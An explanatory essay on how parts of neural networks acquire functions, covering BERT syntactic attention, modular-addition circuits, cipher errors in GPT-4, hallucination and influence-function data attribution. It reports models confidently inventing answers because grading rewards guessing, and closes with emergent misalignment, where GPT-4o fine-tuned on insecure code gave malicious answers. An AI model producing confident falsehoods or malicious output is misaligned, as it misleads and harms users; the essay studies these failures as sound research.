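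A part's selected function can also leave unclear what the part responds to. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts a complaint by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a predator's ancestors lived on flies, and everything small, dark and airborne around them was a fly, then a detector for flies and a detector for small dark flying things would have helped them equally, so their history does not settle which one the animal has. Training data contain many such coincidences. If wheels and road always appeared together in the training photographs, a wheel detector and a road detector would have lowered the loss by the same amount. Testing a unit on a photograph of a wheel without road would show what it responds to now, but that is evidence about its causal role, not its selected function.

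Another difficulty is that a weight preserved for one effect will also have by-products, just as a heart that pumps blood also thumps. So training gives parts a selected function in a weaker sense than evolution gives organs. We can reasonably say that a circuit formed because it lowered the loss, but we need evidence from the training run to say which of its effects did so, and when.

### Whether developers give parts an intended function

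A pedestrian detector as a whole has an intended function, because its engineers want it to detect pedestrians. A circuit inside it doesn't have an intended function in the same way, because no person chose to put it there.

The stone example also shows how a circuit could acquire an intended function later. A developer might find a circuit that detects kerbs, decide to rely on it and write down why. The circuit would then have a function by use, but even an accurate record of that decision would not explain how the circuit came about. Developers can go further and write a structure into the loss, as in one of the experiments below.

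### Stories about finished networks

If selected functions need evidence from training, then studying only the finished network is a poor way to find them. Naomi Saphra argued this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), and the title is her name for research that looks at a network's final state and ignores how it got there. She recounts that Europeans believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg was an honour to the nesting bird, which lovingly fed the chick. Naturalists realised that the bird was being tricked only when they asked how the habit had evolved.

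She worries that a trained network may contain leftovers. A feature may have been useful early in training, when language models behave much like tables of common word sequences, and have lost its use since, as the human tailbone did. Other features may be side effects that never had a use. Evolutionary biologists call these spandrels, after a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In architecture, a spandrel is the tapering space left between the rounded arches that support a dome. The mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the design was built around them, but they are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches. Gould and Lewontin were criticizing the habit of inventing an adaptive story for every trait and replacing it with another when it fails.

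Ablation does not fully protect against mistaken stories about what a feature is for. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes a leftover feature that has become entangled with the rest of the network, so removing it does damage and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network relies on it. Researchers can also make the opposite error and dismiss a feature because it does nothing now. It may have been a necessary step towards a feature that does something, just as webbing for gliding evolved before wings.

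The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings that differ from one female to the next. European scientists took the markings for camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they let the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Ornithologists later found that the finch's favoured hosts lay eggs with more individually distinctive markings than other birds do, that markings are more elaborate on continents where such parasites have a longer history, and that a host species which spreads to an island without parasites loses its egg markings over generations. The last finding is the most convincing because the trait disappeared after its supposed cause did.

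Saphra proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints and check whether their explanation still holds. She concedes that some claims don't require studying a network's training history, and that causal claims need interventions as well. In work she co-authored, text classifiers trained from different random starts fell into clusters that handled new data differently. One cluster might have been just an earlier stage of the other. Checkpoints showed that some networks did move to the better cluster, but that those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on.

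### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, did the equivalent of moving the prinia to an island. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words in a text. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", one head might link "builds" to its subject and another might link it to its object. Earlier researchers had observed these heads in trained models and shown that removing them does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

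In the first test, across 25 models trained from different random starts, the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with the loss or with grammatical ability, though the models may have differed too little for an effect to appear.

The training history looked more promising. The pattern appeared abruptly, about 20,000 steps into training, just as the loss began to fall steeply. Grammatical ability, as measured by BLiMP, jumped shortly afterwards. BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing would give 0.5.

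They then changed the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the usual loss for filling in hidden words. In the second, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. Each setting had three runs, and these are the averages after 100,000 steps:

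| Training | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability. This is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because a model that never had the pattern cannot be harmed by losing a leftover from earlier training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. That is slightly too strong, since the model still scored 0.67, well above chance, and they also say that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of this ability. The penalty used to suppress the pattern also applies to every head that attends closely to a word's grammatical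 neighbours, so some of the damage may come from poorer access to those words, whether or not any head specialises.

The last row of the table is relevant to selection. With syntactic attention suppressed, the loss began a separate steep fall at about 6,000 steps, which the researchers take as a sign of a competing strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out. Lifting the suppression at 3,000 steps gave a slightly better model than ordinary training, though the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Lifting it midway through that early fall gave the worst models, and after longer suppression the pattern never appeared suddenly, as it normally does. Training therefore seems to have favoured syntactic attention because it lowered the loss early on, even though a short delay would have produced a slightly better model. A part can be selected without being the best available,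 as biologists also point out about organs.

The model in the second row differs from the others because its syntactic attention has an intended function. The researchers wrote it into the loss and published their reasons. The model was no better at grammar than the ordinary one and much worse at filling in missing words.

### An induction head and a spare frequency

An induction head is an attention head that continues repetitions. If "Zorbin Quell" appears in a text and "Zorbin" appears again later, the head attends to the earlier "Quell" and raises the probability that "Quell" comes next. This causal role is easy to test by ablating the head on repeated text. An analyst explaining another capacity, such as copying the layout of a list, might give the same head a different role.

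Copying is plausibly the head's selected function, because texts repeat themselves and copying then lowers the loss. How far an analyst can derive such a head from the training objective, and which data produce it, are separate questions. To establish the function as Chen and colleagues did, a researcher would want checkpoints that show the head forming as the loss on repeated text falls, and a training run that prevents it from forming. The head has an intended function only if a developer gives it one.

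Suppose a contract states an old price and corrects it further down, and the model has to fill in the price at the end. The induction head raises the probability of the old price. It is performing its usual causal role. It is also producing the effect that led training to preserve it, so it isn't malfunctioning in Millikan's sense either. The developer would still call this a fault, but can justify that only by appealing to what the model is supposed to do with contracts.

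The sixth frequency in the modular-addition network's input table is probably a by-product, and the rest of the network makes no significant use of it. Nanda and colleagues could detect no role for it in addition, and nobody intended it. Whether it has a selected function is harder to settle. Weight decay should have removed anything useless, so the frequency may still do some small job, or it may be what remains of a sixth component that the other five displaced. Checkpoints from late in the run could help by showing whether the frequency was still shrinking when training stopped.

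## Explaining circuits by the training objective

The developer of the contract model needs a statement of what the model is for, and the network doesn't contain one. The training objective is the closest thing to it. If an analyst could derive a circuit from the objective, the derivation would explain why the network has that circuit instead of another that gives the same answers. The objective might then serve as the missing statement of purpose.

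### Deriving rotation from the margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, produced a derivation of this kind for modular addition. They studied a simpler network than the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, with one layer of neurons that square their inputs:

$$f(a,b)[c] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(u_i(a) + v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c)$$

Each of the $m$ neurons adds one weight for the number $a$ to one for $b$ and squares the sum. It then passes the result, multiplied by a third weight, to every candidate answer $c$.

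The margin of the whole network is the smallest gap between the right answer and its best rival on any pair of inputs:

$$h(\theta) = \min_{a,b}\Big( f(a,b)[a+b] - \max_{c \neq a+b} f(a,b)[c] \Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $a+b$ is taken modulo $p$. The margin $h(\theta)$ means little by itself, because doubling every weight makes every score eight times larger. Morwani and colleagues therefore use the normalised margin, $h(\theta/\|\theta\|)$, which is the margin after dividing all the weights by their overall size, or norm.

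The margin matters because the training objective is the prediction loss plus a small penalty on the norm, much like weight decay. Once a network gets every pair right, larger scores always lower the loss, so without the penalty the weights could grow forever. With a tiny penalty the scores still become large, and the remaining loss comes almost entirely from the pairs with the narrowest gap. Of two networks with the same norm, the one with the larger margin then has the lower loss. In 2019, Wei and colleagues proved the exact result that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the normalised margin of the network that minimises the objective approaches the largest possible value.

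Morwani and colleagues worked out which networks reach that value. Their theorem assumes at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, all $p^2$ pairs as training data, and a particular norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's list of weights, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. The largest normalised margin is then

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}} \cdot \frac{1}{p^{1/2}(p-1)}$$

In every network that reaches it, the weights of each neuron follow cosine waves of a single frequency $\zeta$:

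$$u(a) = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\theta_u + \frac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\Big), \quad v(b) = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\theta_v + \frac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\Big), \quad w(c) = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\theta_w + \frac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\Big)$$

The starting angles must satisfy $\theta_u + \theta_v = \theta_w$. Researchers call weights like these Fourier features, and addition by rotation uses them. The theorem also requires every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ to appear in at least one neuron.

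The proof gets at the worst case through the average. A worst case can't be better than an average, so if a network has the best possible average margin, and all its cases are tied, no other network can have a better worst case. Morwani and colleagues first looked for the neurons that contribute most to the average. A neuron's contribution is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{p-1} U_k\,V_k\,W_{-k}$$

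where $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ measure how much of frequency $k$ the neuron's three lists of weights contain. Three amounts multiply together, while the norm limits the sum of their squares, so it pays to concentrate. A neuron that splits its weights evenly between two frequencies loses 29% of its contribution compared with a neuron that uses one.

Using one frequency is best for a neuron but not for the network, as the earlier example with p = 7 shows. Suppose the waves in the scores have a total amplitude of 1, divided equally among the frequencies in use. This total amplitude is a simplified norm because it ignores the weights that produce the waves.

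| Frequencies | Average wrong score | Best wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

Adding frequencies doesn't change the average score of the wrong answers. It only evens out their scores, and with all three frequencies in use, all the wrong answers have the same score, so the highest wrong score equals the average.

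To compare this with real training, Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons with p = 71 for 40,000 steps. Its margin approached the theoretical maximum, almost every neuron used exactly one frequency, and all 35 frequencies appeared in roughly equal shares. They also trained a network that the theorem doesn't cover, using an ordinary penalty on squared weights and ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Its neurons were slightly less concentrated on one frequency, with about 90% of their strength there.

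Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that gets every pair right without Fourier features, a lookup table with two neurons per pair. The two neurons add up to 1 when both inputs match and cancel out when only one does. For p = 71 the table would need 10,082 neurons. Even with its weights scaled as favourably as possible, its margin under the same norm is about $0.385/p^2$, a sixth of what rotation achieves. This difference in margin is a reason for a network to rotate when it could store a table.

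Morwani and colleagues add that training does not reach such tables because the tables have a lower margin. Their theorem does not establish this, because it identifies the best network for the objective, and gradient descent does not always find the best one. The evidence that gradient descent came close here comes from the trained networks. The theorem also assumes that the training data include all the pairs, so it does not explain why the network of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of them, eventually got the rest right.

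### Limits of the derivation

From the theorem, we would expect 56 frequencies for p = 113, but the transformer used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation. It also finds that the maximum margin requires every frequency, but shows that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough for a large margin. The counts in trained networks fit a logarithmic curve well. So the margin explains why networks use waves, but a network can perform very well with a margin far below the maximum.

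The same circuit can arise without the penalty that drives the margin argument. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) analysed squaring neurons that start with very small weights and train on plain squared error. While a neuron is too small to affect the output, it turns towards the frequency that would reduce the remaining error most. A group of neurons then grows quickly, the loss drops, and the remaining neurons turn towards the error that is left. In one test they encoded the numbers as a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order. Most other studies use an encoding, a 1 in a list of zeros, that contains all frequencies equally. The theory predicts no order in that case, so the order depends on the random starting weights. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only two-layer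 networks, and that real loss curves often lack visible steps.

The type of neuron also matters. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two neurons are enough to add numbers modulo $p$, however many there are, if each neuron takes the sine of its input. With ReLU neurons, a network that adds $m$ numbers needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ of them. For sums of 100 numbers modulo 7, that means at least 11 neurons, and a ReLU network that is always right for sums of 100 numbers can't also be always right for sums of 101. The training objective is the same for both types of neuron, so an analyst might credit it with parts of a circuit that result from the engineer's choice of neuron.

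Two more recent papers support the same view. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a single neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency, though this case is far outside the theorem's condition, which requires $4(p-1)$ neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, write that it is still unclear how training selects these circuits from the data, and they propose an explanation based on the statistics of the training examples. Raising one input by 1 always raises the answer by 1, wrapping round at p, and patterns with that symmetry split naturally into separate frequencies, so on this account the waves come mostly from the task.

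Morwani and colleagues' theorem still holds under its assumptions. But explaining a circuit by "the objective" also depends on the set of examples, the type of network, and how training is started and run.

### Predicting a language model's errors

Nobody has a comparable derivation for language models, but researchers can still reason from the training problem to behaviour. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, call this the teleological approach and take it from cognitive science. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies on buried seeds much less. Someone who knew only how the two species live could have predicted this difference.

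McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model solves in terms of its training task, training data and architecture. They predicted that training a model to predict the next word in Internet text would affect it even on tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should make no difference. They expected more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text or when the task was rare online.

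One of their tests was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are over 100 times more common on the Internet than shifts of 12, although one is no harder than the other. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 correctly as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." From the same sentence with a shift of 12 it produced a fluent line about not being ready for the apocalypse. These are some of its scores from 2023:

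| Task | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

The researchers chose tasks they expected the model to fail, so the scores don't measure its general reliability. The scores are good evidence for the direction of the effect, because the two cases in each row differ mainly in how common they are. The training objective explains why likelihood matters, but it was the same for both cases. The data determine which cases are likely.

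McCoy and colleagues left out the later phase of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, because next-word prediction takes up far more of the process. This omission mattered more after September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did much better than earlier ones on rare variants of tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely ones. On acronyms it scored 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one, but it produced far more hidden reasoning text for the rare one.

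Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so these figures now matter mainly as a test of the method. McCoy and colleagues take both the improvement and the remaining errors as support for it, since OpenAI trained o1 to reason and probably also to predict the next word. That is a fair reading, but it makes the method harder to refute, because almost any mixture of successes and failures fits one of the two objectives unless the analyst predicts in advance how strong each effect will be.

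The approach also does not explain the mechanism. Researchers used it to predict where GPT-4 would go wrong, but it does not show which circuits decode a cipher or how likelihood affects them.

### Two explanations of confident falsehoods

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucination has one explanation based on the training objective and another based on a circuit.

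The first comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation starts with next-word prediction. Take a model and use it as a judge of statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. A false statement that passes this test is also one the model is fairly likely to produce. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound:

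$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the model misjudges statements in an even mix of valid and false ones, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates.

The last term, $\delta$, depends on the training objective. It measures whether the model gives its likelier statements too much or too little probability overall. If the total were too high or too low, rescaling those probabilities would lower the prediction loss, so training pushes $\delta$ towards zero. A model trained well on next-word prediction must therefore produce falsehoods wherever it can't tell true from false. Birthdays are a clear case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20%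 of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes error-free training data, and the errors in real data would lead to more falsehoods.

The bound applies to models trained only on next-word prediction. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining falsehoods to the way models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so always guessing gives the best score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives at most partial credit.

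The argument about grading is less secure than the bound, because Kalai and colleagues did not change the grading and measure the result. A benchmark is also not a training objective, though developers who choose between models by benchmark score apply a similar pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which the people who rate answers for reinforcement learning often prefer confident ones, and the models trained to imitate those raters learn the preference.

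Other researchers attribute hallucinations to something other than the training objective. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents both the training-objective explanation and a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on every input, which would make some falsehoods unavoidable under any objective. Kalai and colleagues respond that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of facts and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". Both can be right, since that program avoids falsehoods by declining most questions.

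The second account comes from attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and produces a "can't answer" response. Features that respond to well-known entities, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, switch it off, so the model answers. A familiar name can switch it off even when the model lacks the fact in question, as happened with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such misfires cause many hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues found matching features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and confirmed their effect by intervening on them, though only in English, according to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*.

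Without examining a network's internals, Kalai and colleagues can say why models in general guess, which facts they get wrong most often, and what change in grading might help. They can't say why Haiku declines to answer about one person and invents something about another. The circuit explains that and gives engineers something to intervene on, but it doesn't explain why the "known" features need so little evidence to override the default.

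The more heavily training penalizes wrong answers, the more evidence a model should need before it switches off its "can't answer" response. If training doesn't penalize wrong guesses, weak evidence should be enough. A developer could test this by training copies of one model under different penalties for wrong answers and measuring how active the "known" features must be before each copy answers.

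The circuit and the training objective don't fit together well in two places. First, "I don't know" is never the best response under the grading that Kalai and colleagues describe, so a circuit that declines by default is surprising. Presumably some part of Haiku's training rewarded declining, and the benchmarks were not the only pressure on it. Second, the best response depends on how likely the answer is to be right, whereas the circuit responds to how familiar the name is. Familiarity is a reasonable clue, since models usually know more about famous people. But nothing in the objective singles it out, and an analyst with only the objective would not have predicted that a famous name could mislead the model.

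### Objective and intent

Suppose a safety assessor has no statement of what a model is meant to do, so judges it by its grading scheme. The assessor asks for someone's birthday and the model invents one. Under that scheme the invention isn't a fault, because a guess was the best response available. The developers would immediately call it a fault. Kalai and colleagues also treat it as a fault when they describe most evaluations as misaligned, and their judgement relies on the purpose of giving trustworthy answers, which the scores leave out.

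A training objective is a proxy for the developers' actual goal, chosen because a computer can calculate it and because it usually rises with that goal. When the two differ, training follows the objective. Nobody wanted GPT-4 to decode a message better when the message was a likely sentence, but the objective explains why it did. The objective can therefore explain a behaviour well and still be a poor standard for judging it. An assessor who treats the objective as the record of intent will count any mistake in it as intended.

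Even a perfect proxy would explain a circuit differently from the way a rationale does. In the modular-addition case, a researcher added a small penalty on the weights, perhaps because such penalties often help networks handle new examples. The penalty favors large margins, and large margins require waves. Only the decision to add the penalty had a reason behind it. The researcher may never have thought about margins, and could not have told an assessor that the waves were there for any purpose.

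The training objective may also be compatible with several circuits. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks for modular addition become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows without limit. One is built from cosine waves, one from square waves, and one from square waves that feed into cosine waves. Their margins differ, so a margin argument could rank them, but real networks often don't reach the maximum margin.

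Defenders of the substitution can fairly reply that objectives are design decisions too, and that people often record the reasons for them. Kalai and colleagues, for example, propose that a test should state a confidence target $t$ in its instructions, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 30% sure should expect to lose 6 points by guessing. With this penalty, answering raises the expected score exactly when the model's confidence is above the target.

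Kalai and colleagues give a complete design rationale for their proposal, which is meant to get models to admit uncertainty. They rejected penalties that match the real harm of each error as impractical, because the harm depends on the application and the user. They also rejected penalties that the instructions don't mention, because developers would then struggle to agree on the right threshold. They assume that a model can estimate its own confidence well enough to act on the target. Because these points are recorded, an assessor could question each one.

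Recorded reasons are not always about behaviour, though. Morwani and colleagues say they chose their unusual norm because it lets them combine neurons freely in the proof.

So the reply succeeds for the objective itself, but it succeeds for the circuits inside the network only where someone can derive the circuit from the objective. Morwani and colleagues did this for modular addition in a network with one layer of squaring neurons. If Anthropic adopted a 90% target for Claude and wrote down why, the record would explain the 9-point penalty but not why the model relies on the familiarity of a name, because nobody chose that. To connect the target to that reliance, an engineer would need a derivation like the one for modular addition, or evidence from the training run.

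## Tracing circuits and habits to training data and reward records

When nobody can derive a circuit from the training objective, the developer can still examine records of the training run, such as the data and the reinforcement learning scores. The data are a natural place to start. GPT-4, for example, had trouble with some ciphers because they are rare on the Internet. But to answer a safety question, an engineer needs to know which texts produced a particular circuit and whether the model would have it without them.

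The surest way to find out whether particular training texts produced a circuit or habit is to retrain the model without them. Doing this for every document in a large model's training data would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect of removing a text with influence functions.

### Giving one example more weight

An influence function estimates how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example, $z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

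$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \Big( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \Big)$$

At the old minimum the average loss has no slope in any direction, but the extra term does have one, so the weights shift until the two slopes cancel. For a small shift $\Delta\theta$, the slope of the average loss changes by $H\Delta\theta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table that gives, for every pair of weights, how much the slope for one changes when the other moves. The slopes cancel when $H\Delta\theta + \epsilon\nabla L(z) = 0$, which gives $\Delta\theta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Any quantity $f$ that depends smoothly on the weights then changes at the rate

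$$\mathcal{I}(z,f) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that more weight on $z$ would raise $f$.

Suppose the toy network with a single weight is again trained, this time on two examples, one with input 2 and target 6 and the other with input 1 and target 8. The average squared error is lowest at a weight of 4, where $H$ is 5 and the slope of the second example's error is −8. The influence of that example on the weight is 8/5, or 1.6. Doubling the example corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.5$, so the estimated rise in the weight is 0.8, and the estimated fall from deleting the example is also 0.8. Retraining gives a rise of 0.67 and a fall of 1. The estimates have the right sign but are off in size because the formula is exact only for tiny changes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) accordingly describes the standard method as a local analysis of reweighting.

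Language models need further shortcuts, because the Hessian for a model with 14 million weights would have about 200 trillion entries. An approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the loss gradients at its outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models. The derivation of influence functions also assumes that training has reached a minimum, and a language model in the middle of training is far from one.

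These shortcuts can fail. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compared EK-FAC with a new method on the public model Pythia-2.8B, and both performed poorly, perhaps because none of the 400 training texts compared mattered much to the sentence under test. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings also sometimes gave different results. Still, an influence score is only a guess about the data until someone checks it by retraining the model.

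### From an induction head to its training text

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained their models, which were small enough to make this practical. They applied influence functions to single parts of a model, including the induction heads that continue repetitions. Normally $f$ is the model's loss on a test sentence and the calculation covers all the weights or whole layers of them, but they changed both $f$ and the set of weights covered.

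They first chose an attention head to study. They gave the model short random sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read, each repeated once. They then scored every head on how much it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. In the smallest model, which has 14 million weights and 24 heads, the top head's score rose steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000 of training. They analysed the training samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999.

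Next they restricted the calculation to that head's own weights, which form four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Leaving out the rest of the model's weights makes the Hessian much smaller and filters out whatever else the model was learning at the time.

They then replaced the test loss with a probe, a measure of how well the unit does its job. For an induction head, the probe is how strongly its output raises the score of the correct continuation in repeated random sequences. The sequences are random so that a head can't do well by having memorised common phrases.

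Finally, they scored all 1,024,000 training samples from the window and ranked them:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\top}\, \hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f_{\text{probe}}$$

Here $\theta_h$ stands for the head's weights and $\hat H$ for the EK-FAC approximation.

The most influential samples were mostly repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, program code and database dumps. One consisted of the same four letters over and over. The top tenth of the samples contributed up to half of the total influence.

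To test the ranking, Chen, Luo and Pan trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, keeping the original data order and random seeds. In some runs they excluded the top-ranked samples from training, and in others they added extra copies of them shortly before the head normally forms. They selected about a tenth of the samples in the window, or 12% in one of the duplication runs. Deleting the samples made the induction head form later and duplicating them made it form earlier, while deleting or duplicating random samples made almost no difference. They found the same effects for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

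Earlier researchers had already linked texts with repeated word pairs to induction heads, and influence scores in small models tend to favour texts that share tokens with the test. To check whether the method was finding more than this kind of repetition, the team built a control set that matched the selected samples in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and statistical variety. Duplicating the control set had less effect than duplicating the selected samples.

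They also tested the explanation on text that didn't exist before. They gave the 2,000 top samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 structural patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score in all four models:

| Weights | Score without added text | Score with added text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
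| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

This is good evidence that the structure of the text matters more than its subject. The scores come from the end of a short stretch of training, so they probably measure an early advantage.

### The same head in the end

In the deletion runs, the selected samples changed when the head formed, but it formed with or without them. Models that never learned from the samples eventually reached scores similar to those of models that saw them twice. Chen, Luo and Pan take these runs to show that the samples are necessary for the head to develop, which is a stronger claim than their curves support.

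Other results in the paper support this. The influential samples were spread evenly across the window, with no cluster before the head's sudden rise. Swapping them for influential samples from earlier or later in training worked just as well. The score kept rising even when the training program left out a random 95% of the samples. The team concludes that the head arises from the training text as a whole, and that the influential samples mainly affect how fast it forms.

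This limits what the ranking can contribute to a design rationale. Suppose an assessor asks why the contract model has a head that copies the old price. The attribution would produce a list of XML files and LaTeX documents. If the developer removed them all, the next model would develop the same head a little later and make the same mistake. The list can explain why the head formed at step 1,500 instead of step 1,800, but the model has the head because copying lowers the loss, which an engineer could have explained without computing influence scores.

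In conventional software, a project that drops `REQ_123` can delete the function that fulfils it. None of the selected samples corresponds to the induction head in this way. Chen and colleagues' penalty on syntactic attention was a harsher test because it kept that structure from forming. The equivalent for an induction head would be to remove all repetition from the training text, which is hardly possible because almost every document repeats names and phrases.

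In the same experiments, the team measured how much better a model predicts text late in a long passage than near its start, a common measure of its ability to learn from context. This ability improved when the induction head formed early and worsened when it formed late. The team calls this causal evidence that the head supports the ability, but concedes that something else may drive both. For example, extra repetitive text could have trained other parts of the model to use context too.

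Restricting the calculation to one head also leaves out the indirect help a text can give that head. Induction heads typically rely on previous-token heads earlier in the network, so a text can help an induction head by shaping the parts that feed it. In the 160-million-weight model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A trace from data to a particular head might therefore not hold in the next training run, even if the model as a whole still copies.

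The team did not retrain larger models, but it ran the ranking on the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The top samples there were more abstract, such as alphabetical word lists, numbered television episodes and tables of monthly figures. They look like plausible training material for a copying head, but lists and tables are common on the web, and a reader who expects repetition will easily find it. Given the unreliable scores on Pythia-2.8B, these examples show which texts the method picks in larger models, but not whether those texts had any effect.

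### A persona behind broad misconduct

Copying is harmless and obviously useful, but safety engineers would more often want to trace bad behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI have done part of that work for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training the finished model further on a small dataset) can corrupt its behaviour well beyond the subject of the data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

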